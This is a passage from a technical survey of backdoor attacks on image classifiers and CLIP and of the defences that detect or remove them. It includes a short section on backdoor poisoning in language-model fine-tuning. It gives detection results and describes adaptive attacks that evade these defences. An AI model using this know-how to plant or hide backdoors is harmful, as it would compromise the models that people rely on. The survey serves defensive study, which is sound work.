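| Share of the target class poisoned | Heatmap clustering: sensitivity, specificity | Activation clustering: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9%, 100% | 90.8%, 96.7% |
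| 15% | 100%, 100% | 99.3%, 72.5% |
| 10% | 92.9%, 100% | 96.2%, 86.2% |
| 5% | 90.8%, 99.9% | 20.7%, 59.9% |
| 2% | 0%, 53.9% | 0%, 54.0% |

At 2%, both methods flagged almost half of the clean images and none of the poisoned ones, although the backdoor still worked perfectly. Chan and Ong did not test poisoning rates below about 5% of the target class. Their filter could fail similarly at 2%, because a mixture model with two curves may also split the clean images when the poisoned group is very small.

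In the same experiments, both methods also found most of the poisoned images in clean-label attacks when at least 5% of the class was poisoned. Schulth and colleagues then made the sticker fainter without changing its area. They poisoned a third of the target class by adding or subtracting 128, 64 or 32 from the colour values, and tested the attack with a full-strength sticker.

| Strength of the sticker in training | Attack success rate | Sensitivity of heatmap clustering | Sensitivity of activation clustering |
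|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 64 | 78% | 74% | 90% |
| 32 | 26% | 58% | 74% |

The sticker always covered nine pixels, so these losses come from its faintness, not its size. A fainter sticker also makes the backdoor work much less often. Activation clustering caught more of the faint stickers than heatmap clustering did, though it also flagged more clean images, so the results do not support the paper's statement that heatmap clustering is consistently better. Heatmap clustering is also far slower. The paper suggests using activation clustering first, and heatmap clustering only for classes that look suspicious.

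In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) first find the target class and then filter its images, as Chan and Ong do. They compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the values in a hidden layer and average it over all positions in each feature map. This averaging prevents the split in the signal that occurs in pixel gradients when the trigger's position varies between images.

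The defender needs at least one known clean image per class. For every other image, they measure the angle between its gradient and that of the clean reference image. These angles are similar in a clean class but widely spread in the target class. The method flags a class if its spread exceeds the median by more than about 7.4, in the same units as Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. Chan and Ong did not specify a rule of this kind.

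To filter the images, the defender finds the gradient that is farthest from the reference and computes for each image

s = (1 − cos a) / ((1 − cos a) + (1 − cos b))

where a is the angle to the farthest gradient and b the angle to the reference. An image at 20 degrees from the farthest gradient and 120 degrees from the reference has a score of 0.04. The threshold is 0.05, so the method removes it. At 25 and 115 degrees the score is 0.06, and the image stays for now. The defender repeats the calculation with the remaining images, and stops when the distribution of scores has settled. The reference image determines which group is poisoned, so the method does not need the poisoned images to be a minority.

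Yuan and colleagues tested ten attacks, including overlays, warping, clean-label attacks and triggers specific to each image, and report better detection than existing methods. They compared their method with eight others, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, but not with Chan and Ong's, which is the closest to theirs. That comparison would have shown whether the improvement comes from using gradients or from moving them to a layer inside the network.

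*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham et al., 2025) also finds the poisoned classes first, then extracts the most important part of the trigger before looking for individual poisoned images. A defender can look at the extracted pattern and judge whether it is plausible, as with Chan and Ong's poison signal.

*GradSentry* (2026) applies gradient filtering to the fine-tuning of language models and does not need the gradients to share a common direction. For each training example, it computes the singular values of the gradient matrix for the output layer's weights. These values tend to be more even for poisoned examples than for clean ones, where a few dominate. In tests on three question-answering datasets against an attacker who knew the method, it caught every poisoned example, but on one dataset more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean.

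## Searching for triggers of unknown size

A defender who has only the finished model, not its training set, must first decide how much of an image the search for a trigger may change. If the limit is tight, the search misses large triggers, as Neural Cleanse did on GTSRB once the trigger covered about a fifth of the image. With a loose limit, the search finds a pattern for every class, even in a model without a backdoor. In the extreme case, it can replace the whole image with a picture of the target class.

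### Patterns that work on clean models

Much smaller changes can also control a clean model. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that alters a model's predictions for most images. *BackWeak* (2025) defines a perturbation v as universal if

P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

Here k(x) is the predicted class of image x, δ is the share of images on which the perturbation may fail, and ε limits the perturbation's size. The definition requires only that the predicted class change, whereas a trigger has to produce the attacker's class. If ε is large enough, though, a search can usually find a perturbation that produces a chosen class too.

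Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, measured how small such patterns can be when they only have to work on one base class. The patterns they found for the 90 pairs of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 network changed an average of 44 of the 1,024 pixels, fewer than a 7 by 7 patch covers. Changing 822 pixels (1.6% of the image) made a clean classifier for larger photographs label 70% of the test photographs of loggerhead turtles "kangaroo". Patterns that work on every class usually have to be larger, which leaves Neural Cleanse some ability to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones.

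That margin is often too small, as with the aeroplane-like pattern that Neural Cleanse found on CIFAR-10. *Pick your Poison* links this failure to universal perturbations, because the search for a trigger and the search for a universal perturbation optimise the same loss. It reports the same problem on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where Neural Cleanse could find a highly successful pattern for any class.

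### Why every search needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no choice of limit can solve this problem in general. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. In a second example, with unaltered training data, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

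A detector can examine the data or the model, but not how they were produced. Images of cats with hats could come from an attacker or from owners who dress up their pets. If both sources produce the same dataset, the detector must give the same answer for both, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm. To tell the two cases apart, it needs an assumption about natural images or about the attack.

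One such assumption is that the trigger is small, and a hat used as a trigger violates it while looking ordinary. Reese and colleagues also report that reconstruction works poorly on triggers that resemble harmless patterns. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that when attackers use natural features to hide a trigger, an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average model output on images with a certain feature when the training set contains k such images. The strength of the feature is then

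s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The trigger has no effect with no poisoned images and controls the prediction with all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between, whatever the trigger's size.

To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then removed the training images with the highest scores, usually 10% of the set, and trained a new model. Across eight attacks, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85%. The assumption failed when they poisoned 5% of the training set, because half of the poisoned images were already enough for the backdoor to work. Adding one more changed nothing, so the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead solved this.

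The method needs the training set and an enormous amount of computation. A defender who has only the model must assume something else.

### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

*Pick your Poison* assumes that a repair removes the backdoor but leaves a model's natural weaknesses in place. Its method, calibrated trigger inversion, has three steps:

1. Copy the model and train the copy briefly on a small set of trusted images. This training keeps the weights close to the original ones but pushes the internal representations of images away from those in the original model.
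2. For each class, search for a pattern that makes the original model predict that class while the repaired copy still gives the correct answer.
3. Score each pattern by how differently the two models respond to it, and use the highest score to judge the model.

A real trigger should fool only the original model, while a pattern that looks like an aeroplane should fool both models and so fail the second condition. The search doesn't penalize the pattern's size, so the defender doesn't have to choose a limit.

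The third step of the printed algorithm appears to contain an error. It takes the pattern's success rate on the original model and subtracts the copy's accuracy on the same images. A perfect trigger would score 100% − 100% = 0, while a natural pattern that fools both models would score 100% − 0% = 100%. Subtracting the pattern's success rate on the copy instead would rank the trigger above the natural pattern, as intended.

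The table shows the AUROC for six attacks on an 18-layer network.

| Attack | Type of trigger | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive Patch | Patch | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive Blend | Overlay | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Refool | Reflection | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | Warping | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial clean-label | Calculated perturbation | 0.68 | 0.55 |

On ImageNet, the method detected patch, overlay and reflection triggers about equally well, although the researchers trained only a few models per attack. The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. An AUROC of 0.65 means a clean model looks more suspicious than a backdoored one about a third of the time.

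In a separate test with a patch covering less than 1% of the image, calibrated inversion outperformed Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images tested. The researchers did not vary the trigger's size and acknowledge that their study shows little about its effect.

They also designed a counterattack that targets this assumption. An attacker who controls the training can confine the backdoor to a small random subset of the weights, where it is hard for the repair to reach. The attack still succeeded at least 75% of the time after the repair, and the AUROC was at most 0.66.

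### From the whole image to a few pixels

*Adaptive Perturbation Generation for Multiple Backdoors Detection* (2022) tries several limits on perturbation area and strength in turn. It assumes that at least one combination will push clean images towards the target class.

1. Allow every pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
2. Follow the gradient to change each clean image until the model misclassifies it. Any wrong class will do.
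3. Check whether one class receives an unusually large share of the predictions. The threshold for the anomaly index is 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and higher for datasets with more classes.
4. If no class stands out, keep only the 25% of pixels with the largest gradients, double the allowed change, and try again.
5. Continue to shrink the area, eventually to less than 1% of the image, and double the allowed change until it reaches the full range.

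As the search proceeds, it allows stronger changes over a smaller area. On a 32 by 32 image, counting a full change of one pixel as 1, the allowed changes add up to about 32 in the first round, 16 in the second, and 10 at the end, when ten pixels can change fully. The search avoids strong changes over a large area, which a loose limit would allow, because they activated neurons unrelated to the backdoor.

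A small experiment supports searching different areas. It compared ten clean CIFAR-10 models with ten whose trigger was a 4 by 4 patch and ten whose trigger was an overlay of random noise. With the allowed change fixed at 8, the overlay models were easy to tell from clean ones once the search could alter more than 16 by 16 pixels, but the patch models looked like clean ones at every size. The patch models became detectable when the search was limited to 8 by 8 pixels at the trigger's corner and could make stronger changes.

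The main test used 60 backdoored and 60 clean models for each attack and dataset. The table's percentages appear to be the share of backdoored models each method detected. False alarms affect only the AUROC, which is reported separately.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive search, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse, TinyImageNet | Adaptive search, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small squares | 90% | 97% | 63% | 73% |
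| Large squares | 73% | 93% | 18% | 48% |
| Overlay, 10% opacity | 97% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Overlay, 5% opacity | 58% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| Warping | 87% | 90% | 72% | 78% |
| Different for each image | 20% | 37% | 7% | 13% |

The adaptive search had the largest advantage on large squares and very faint overlays. It still missed more than half of the large squares on TinyImageNet and, on both datasets, most of the triggers that differ from image to image. Neural Cleanse did surprisingly well with overlays at 10% opacity, so faint overlays don't always evade it, although Huang and colleagues had found that it missed one on GTSRB.

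Another test varied the size of a white square trigger from 2 by 2 to 14 by 14 pixels, with 24 backdoored CIFAR-10 models per size. Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell sharply above 12 by 12. The adaptive search detected at least 62.5% of the models at every size, including 14 by 14, which covers 19% of the image.

The printed step size is puzzling because 40 steps of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change a pixel by at most 0.04, or about 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Doubling the limit beyond that would have no effect unless the steps also became larger. Anyone who reimplements the method should check this, because strong changes exposed the patches.

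Since the search doesn't target one class at a time, the computation it needs hardly depends on the number of classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it processed images 27 times as fast as Neural Cleanse.

### Changing how the search represents a trigger

Tao and colleagues still assumed that a small pattern exists but changed how they searched for it. Neural Cleanse multiplies a mask by a pattern, and each can keep the other from changing. If the mask is close to zero at some pixel, the pattern there hardly affects the loss, so the search barely changes it. The mask, in turn, doesn't grow where the pattern resembles the image, because a larger mask there wouldn't reduce the loss.

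The search then tends to settle on many faint changes that all seem necessary. For one pair of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and reached a success rate of 66%, while Tao and colleagues' method changed 39 pixels and reached 83%.

They dropped the mask and gave each colour value two variables, one for brightening and one for darkening. The amount of brightening is

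½ × (tanh(b) + 1) × 255

and the formula for darkening is the same. If b is −3, the change is 0.6. At 0 it is 127.5, and at 3 it is 254. The curve is flat at both ends, so the search can easily leave a value almost unchanged or change it fully. A penalty built from similar curves approximates the number of changed pixels.

The search needs separate variables for darkening and brightening a pixel. If a single tanh curve runs from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" lies at its steepest point, where the search is unlikely to stay. When Tao and colleagues tried a single curve, the search changed all 1,024 pixels.

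A small pattern can sometimes activate a backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image. Tao and colleagues tested four downloaded models with warping triggers, using the usual threshold of 2.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse index | New search index |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| GTSRB | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

According to the paper, the models had learned simple features of the warp, such as curly lines, which a few pixels can imitate. In one CIFAR-10 model with an almost invisible pattern over the whole image, the index rose from 0.77 to 2.28. These results suggest that the size of the attacker's trigger matters less than the size of the smallest pattern with the same effect. But each case had only one model, two of the values barely pass the threshold, and the paper gives no indices for comparable clean models.

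The new search made little difference for ordinary patches. Tao and colleagues put it into K-arm, an existing scanner that used Neural Cleanse's optimisation, and tested 100 models from each of three rounds of the US programme's competition. Accuracy stayed at 85% in one round and rose from 91% to 92% and from 87% to 89% in the other two.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues found in *Gradient Shaping* (2024) that attackers can make backdoors harder for gradient-based searches to recover, so better optimisation may not be enough against a prepared attacker.

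### Starting from a triggered image

Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, reverse the direction of the search. They start with an image that contains the trigger and, for each of the other classes, look for the smallest change that would move the image from the target class to that class. They assume that moving it to its true class takes an unusually small change because the image still has the features of that class. Chan and Ong used a similar difference to find the base class.

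This shouldn't depend much on the trigger's size. For a large square, the change probably only has to erase enough of it to stop the backdoor from activating.

Rah and Cho trained MNIST models to read a 9 with a white square in the bottom right corner as a 0, with 3% of the data poisoned. They ran 50 tests for each size.

| Trigger | Share of the image | Neural Cleanse | Rah and Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
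| 1 by 1 | 0.1% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 by 2 | 0.5% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 by 3 | 1.1% | 98% | 96% |
| 4 by 4 | 2.0% | 94% | 96% |
| 8 by 8 | 8.2% | 0% | 98% |
| 16 by 16 | 32.7% | 0% | 94% |

The average detection rate was 96.3%, compared with 64.3% for Neural Cleanse. In its original MNIST test, Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image, but in the new experiment it failed with a smaller one. The new experiment covers only one pair of classes, so it can't establish a general limit for either method.

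The two methods being compared also use different data, since Neural Cleanse needs only clean images while Rah and Cho's method needs triggered ones, which a defender may not have before an attack. Rah and Cho propose examining misclassified images, but ordinary mistakes could look similar. For example, if a clean model reads an untidy 9 as a 4, a small change to the image will often turn the prediction back to 9.

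Rah and Cho report no false-alarm rate. Their formula for the anomaly index, like NeuronInspect's, omits the factor of 1.4826. If they calculated the index as printed, about 9% of values in a normal distribution would be low enough to cross the threshold. The method therefore needs to be tested on clean models' mistakes before anyone relies on it.

### Global and local probes in image-text models

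A large model can have so many natural weaknesses that searching for the trigger itself is unattractive. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead look for any change that strongly disturbs how CLIP represents an image. They assume that a backdoor makes the model unusually sensitive to changes with roughly the same spatial form as its trigger.

They compared two attacks on CLIP that both have "mushroom" as the target class. BadCLIP uses an optimised patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the bottom right corner, while BadVision spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Starting from 256 clean photographs of other things, they applied two probes:

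- The global probe may change every pixel, but only slightly.
- The local probe may replace a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the centre with anything.

Both probes follow the gradient to move the image's representation as far as possible from the original. Neither uses the trigger or the target class. The researchers then measured how much the probability of "mushroom" rose compared with a random starting pattern and where this class ranked among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

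| Attack | Probe | Rise in the target's probability | Target's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole image) | Global | 30.61 points | 1st |
| BadVision (whole image) | Local | 0.03 points | 218th |
| BadCLIP (patch) | Global | 0.11 points | 147th |
| BadCLIP (patch) | Local | 3.43 points | 1st |

The local probe exposed BadCLIP's target even though the probe had four times the trigger's area and was in a different place. A defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger's exact size or position. But using only one probe still means assuming one kind of trigger, because a patch cannot reproduce a pattern that extends far beyond its edges, and a faint global change cannot reproduce the strong contrast of an opaque patch.

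A wrong assumption about trigger size can also make the repair fail. InverTune, an earlier defence for CLIP, uses a local patch to identify the target class before it reconstructs the trigger. It correctly identified the target class as "banana" for a BadCLIP model with a local trigger. When Wang, Cai and colleagues trained the same attack with a global trigger, InverTune identified "screen" instead, and the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time after the repair. Giving InverTune the correct class reduced this to 3.5%.

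GARD trains the model, without specifying a class, to give each disturbed image the same representation as the clean original and to keep matching clean images with their text. The table shows the attack success rate after training with different probes.

| Probes used | BadCLIP (patch) | BadVision (whole image) |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean images only | 99.9% | 73.9% |
| Local only | 0.3% | 36.6% |
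| Global only | 99.8% | 1.0% |
| Both | 0.8% | 0.6% |

With both probes, the success rate of each of the six attacks fell below 1% on both versions of CLIP tested. It stayed below 1% when attackers who knew the defence adapted BadCLIP and BadVision to resist it.

The local probe should be larger than the trigger. Against BadCLIP's 16 by 16 patch, a probe of the same size left the attack with a 6.6% success rate, while probes of 24, 32 and 48 pixels a side all reduced it to below 1%. One of the six attacks used a 40 by 40 patch, larger than the standard probe. GARD removed that backdoor too, but training on a large set of clean images alone also removed it, so this case is weak evidence that a probe smaller than the trigger is enough.

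Wang, Cai and colleagues used 20,000 clean images for the repair. With 1,000, the attack success rate after the repair was still 14.6% for BadCLIP and 87.6% for BadVision. The images also have to be free of the trigger. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 raised BadCLIP's rate from 0.8% to 19%, and adding two raised it to 69%.

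## Finding and removing the trigger in an incoming image

A defender can also leave a backdoored model unchanged and clean each image before the model classifies it. An attack image contains the trigger, unlike the clean images that Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect use. But the defender has only one image at a time, so they can't combine the gradients of hundreds of poisoned images the way Chan and Ong do. The defender also has to keep the object in the picture recognisable, which gets harder as the trigger grows.

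### Gradients at a late layer instead of the pixels

Two early defences of this kind, SentiNet and Februus, find the trigger with Grad-CAM, the method behind the heat maps of object detectors described earlier. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are small grids that record how strongly a learned feature is present in each part of the image. If y is the score of a class before softmax, the weight of feature map Aᵏ is its average gradient over all Z cells:

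αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heat map is then

H = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The gradients determine only how much weight each feature gets, and the positions come from the feature maps. An input gradient instead has a separate derivative for every pixel value.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to parts of a ship and has the values 3 and 3 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The second responds to the trigger and is 0 except for a 2 at the bottom right. If the average gradients for "frog" are −0.5 and 2, the weighted sum is negative in three cells and 4 at the bottom right, so only that cell remains in the heat map. On a 32 by 32 image, the cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, even if the trigger is a single pixel.

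Real maps are finer than this but still coarse. In VGG-16, a common network for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the map has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph smooths it but adds no detail.

Grad-CAM maps show less detail than pixel-level maps, but they are specific to one class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that pixel-level maps looked almost the same for both classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal that matched the chosen class. A defender who wants to know which part of an image led to the prediction "frog" needs this specificity more than fine detail.

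### SentiNet: testing the region on other images

A heat map always highlights something, even in a clean image. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, therefore test whether the highlighted region also controls the prediction in other images:

1. Divide the image into segments, classify each segment separately, and note the two most confident classes other than the model's prediction.
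2. Compute a heat map for the predicted class and for each of these two classes. Keep the cells above 15% of each map's maximum.
3. Subtract the regions of the other classes from that of the predicted class. In a face with a trigger, this removes the face and leaves the trigger.
4. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many the model now assigns to the predicted class.
5. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same images and record the model's average confidence.

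Step 5 controls for occlusion. A large piece of an ordinary object can also change many predictions, because it covers what was there before. If noise of the same shape also lowers the model's confidence, the region may be changing predictions only because of its size. A small trigger changes most predictions, while noise in its place lowers confidence only slightly. Chou and colleagues fit a curve to the share of changed predictions and the confidence under noise for clean images, and flag any image that lies too far beyond it.

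| Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan Attack, square on faces | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| BadNets, flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| Adversarial patch, about 25% of the image | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| The same patch, printed and filmed | 93.7% | 90.2% |

SentiNet treats the adversarial patches the same way as backdoor triggers, although the patches fool a model that has no backdoor. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on stop signs to that network's coarser heat map, which had 12 by 12 cells, compared with 16 by 16 in the face network. A coarse region includes parts of the sign along with the flower. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different networks, triggers and types of image.

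SentiNet works only when the trigger is confined to one area, and Guo and colleagues add that the trigger should be small and have recognisable edges. When Chou and colleagues tested adversarial patches, partly transparent ones larger than about 35% of the image escaped detection and still fooled the model 90% of the time. Noise of that size hides most of the object, so the control in step 5 can no longer separate an attack from ordinary occlusion.

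An overlay trigger causes a different problem because it lets the attacker change every pixel. Chou and colleagues showed that an attacker with this much control can make Grad-CAM highlight almost any chosen region, but they set this aside because their attacker controls only a small patch. Patches give the attacker far less freedom, and when Chou and colleagues optimised them both to fool the model and to stay out of the heat map, at best about 10% of attempts achieved both.

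### Februus: removing and repainting the region

SentiNet only flags an attack, which is of little use to a self-driving car that still has to read the sign. *DeepCleanse* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) proposed a method, later renamed Februus, that repairs the image instead. It removes the region with the highest heat-map values, repaints the gap and passes the result to the unchanged model. It does this to every image, without checking for an attack.

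The defender uses clean images to set the cut-off for removal in advance, choosing the one that removes the largest region while reducing accuracy by less than 2%. Leaving the removed region empty could lower accuracy by up to 10%, so Doan and colleagues fill it with a generative adversarial network. One network repaints the gap, while two others learn to tell real images from repainted ones, one using the whole image and the other using the repainted part. Training requires only unlabelled images with gaps of random size and position.

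Before the repair, the attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets in the table. BTSR contains images of Belgian traffic signs, and VGGFace2 images of faces.

| Dataset | Trigger | Success rate after | Accuracy on triggered images after | Accuracy on clean images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flower, 6.3% of the image | 0.25% | 90.1% | 90.8%, 90.2% |
| GTSRB | Post-it note | 0% | 96.6% | 96.8%, 95.1% |
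| BTSR | Flower, 2% of the image | 0.12% | 97.0% | 97.0%, 95.6% |
| VGGFace2 | Flag badge or tattoo | 0% | 91.8% | 91.9%, 91.8% |

On both sets of traffic signs, the model classified repaired images more accurately if they had contained a trigger than if they had been clean. This is probably because Februus paints over the area that Grad-CAM highlights, which is the trigger if there is one and otherwise the most informative part of the sign. The coarse heat map may also lower accuracy. In the GTSRB network, three layers each halve the grid before the last convolutional layer, so the map has only 4 by 4 cells. Each cell covers 6% of the image, 64 times the area of a dot trigger.

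Doan and colleagues also enlarged the note on GTSRB. When it measured 16 by 16 pixels, or 25% of the image, the attack's success rate after the repair was still only 1.93%, but accuracy had dropped to 80.6%. Accuracy began to fall when the note covered about 14% of the image. Februus therefore blocks a large opaque trigger more easily than it recovers the right answer, because the repainting network has to generate whatever the trigger covered.

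Guo and colleagues state that Februus can handle triggers covering up to 25% of a CIFAR-10 image and 50% of a face. The Februus paper reports the 25% result for GTSRB, not CIFAR-10, and says only that trends in the other tasks were similar. The published success rates are therefore not enough to support the 50% figure.

The defence was weaker when the trigger worked only on certain base classes. Doan and colleagues poisoned images of 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset, and Februus reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 15%. Removing more of each image would have reduced it further but would also have lowered accuracy. They also tried to train a model whose heat map would avoid the trigger. As they put more weight on hiding the trigger, the attack success rate fell and the model's average confidence dropped below 20%, which a defender could notice.

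### Shrinking and padding the image

A simpler defence moves the trigger without finding it. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models with a 3 by 3 square trigger in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square's grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not.

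One defence shrinks each image by a few pixels and adds black borders of random width to restore its size. A 32 by 32 image shrunk by four pixels fits into the original frame in 25 positions. Only one of them puts the trigger back in its corner, and even then the trigger is smaller than before. The table shows the attack success rates on a 34-layer network.

| Trigger | No defence | Mirror image | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
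|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque 3 by 3 square | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| The same square at 20% opacity | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Symmetrical clean-label trigger | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

Shrinking the image by four pixels lowered clean accuracy by about 3 percentage points on this network and 4 on VGG-19. Shrinking needs almost no computing time and no access to the model's weights, so a customer of an online service could use it. Changing the colours or adding noise did not work. The strongest noise reduced clean accuracy on the 34-layer network to 36%, but the attack with the opaque square still succeeded every time.

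The faint trigger in the table is called "blended", but it covers only nine pixels, so it doesn't test overlays. The closest test used a universal adversarial perturbation, which usually covers the whole image, as the trigger. Shrinking the image by four pixels reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 12.4% on VGG-19 and 6.2% on the 34-layer network. Such a pattern changes from pixel to pixel, so even a small shift misaligns it. An overlay with broad areas of one colour, like a cartoon, should be less affected by a shift.

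Large patches should also be harder to displace. If a 3 by 3 square moves two pixels up and two to the left, 11% of it overlaps its old position. For a 14 by 14 square, the overlap is 73%.

An attacker who expects this defence can defeat it by randomly flipping, shrinking and padding the poisoned images before training. The opaque square then worked on every image that the defender had shrunk by four pixels, and the faint square on at least 98.7% of them. The defence worked again only when the defender shrank images by more than the attacker had allowed for. Attackers use much the same method to make a trigger work in front of a camera, varying its size and position.

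### TRIM: repainting one region at a time

TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, introduced, locates the trigger without gradients. It needs only the model's predictions:

1. Divide the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects.
2. Set aside every region that covers more than 25% of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
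3. Repaint one of the remaining regions and classify the altered image. If the prediction changes, mark the region as suspicious.
4. Restore the image and repeat step 3 for each of the other regions.
5. Repaint all suspicious regions together and use the resulting prediction.

TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it has tested. If a later image contains a very similar region, TRIM reuses the earlier decision.

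In the main test of trigger size, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used 7-by-7-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. They compared TRIM to shrinking and padding images, to ZIP, which purifies the whole image, and to FLARE, which was designed to clean datasets. The table gives averages over three attacks.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.98% | 83.41% |
| Shrinking and padding | 13.06% | 76.43% |
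| ZIP | 63.93% | 68.75% |
| FLARE | 7.06% | 45.66% |
| TRIM | 1.07% | 85.49% |

With FLARE, the model misclassifies more than half of all clean images, so it is hardly usable, even though FLARE's success rate looks close to TRIM's. For the same three attacks with 3 by 3 triggers, the average success rate was 3.1% with TRIM and 8.9% with shrinking and padding. The larger trigger was therefore easier for TRIM, probably because it is easier to outline, and harder for shrinking and padding, as the overlap calculation suggests.

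The clean accuracies are difficult to explain. Clean accuracy is higher with TRIM than with no defence, although repainting parts of a clean image should not help to classify it. With 3 by 3 triggers, shrinking and padding lowered clean accuracy from above 90% to 42% in one model and 86% in another. Li and colleagues measured much smaller losses, so the comparison probably understates how well shrinking and padding can work.

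The results with 3 by 3 triggers give a more believable estimate of how much TRIM lowers clean accuracy. Over five attacks, average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.6% to 76.8% on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The average attack success rates after the repair were 3.8% and 5.1%, respectively.

### The area limit and large triggers

TRIM's test cannot distinguish a trigger from the object being classified, because repainting either can change the prediction. The area limit prevents TRIM from removing a bird that fills half of a clean photograph, but TRIM may remove one that fills 10% as a trigger. Such removals probably account for part of the lost accuracy.

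Raising the limit exposes more objects to this error. In a related test on ImageNet-10 with a 24-by-24-pixel patch, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied how many candidate regions TRIM may repaint. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 79.1% and the attack success rate was 90.7%.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 78.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.35 | 62.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.50 | 38.2% | 12.1% |
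| 0.75 | 37.4% | 12.4% |

More repainting also made the attack succeed more often, perhaps because the model sometimes predicts the target class by chance once the object is gone.

A low limit protects the object, but it also protects any large trigger. A patch of 17 by 17 pixels covers 28% of a CIFAR-10 image, so TRIM would set it aside in step 2 and never test it. Februus has no such fixed limit and still blocked a trigger at 25%. A large patch with several colours could also escape if the segmentation divides it into pieces below the limit. Repainting one piece may then leave enough of the trigger to keep the prediction unchanged, in which case TRIM would mark none of the pieces.

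The published tests cover neither case. A 7 by 7 trigger is larger than a 3 by 3 one but still covers only 4.8% of a 32 by 32 image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose the limit of 25% because success rates were lowest between 20% and 30%, but the best limit depends on the triggers they used. TRIM discards very small regions before testing, so it might miss a single-pixel trigger in a large photograph.

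### Faint triggers, input-aware triggers and speed

For blended triggers, TRIM reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 6.1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. ZIP reduced it further on CIFAR-10, to 3.6%, but failed on ImageNet-10, where the rate was still 88.1%. The table's caption gives the size of all triggers as 3 by 3 pixels. If that includes the blended ones, they were faint patches like those of Li and colleagues, and TRIM's success with them does not extend to overlays. A translucent pattern over the whole image has no outline, and repainting one object removes only the part of the pattern on it.

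Input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image, were the hardest case that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested. TRIM reduced their success rate from 98.1% to 16.3%, compared with 21.6% for FLARE, 31.4% for ZIP and 47.3% for shrinking and padding. TRIM also lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 86.0%. A stored description of one trigger helps little in recognising the next, and the patterns are also harder to isolate as regions. Abbasi and colleagues report that defences that work on incoming images are generally weak against input-aware triggers and triggers trained to withstand transformations.

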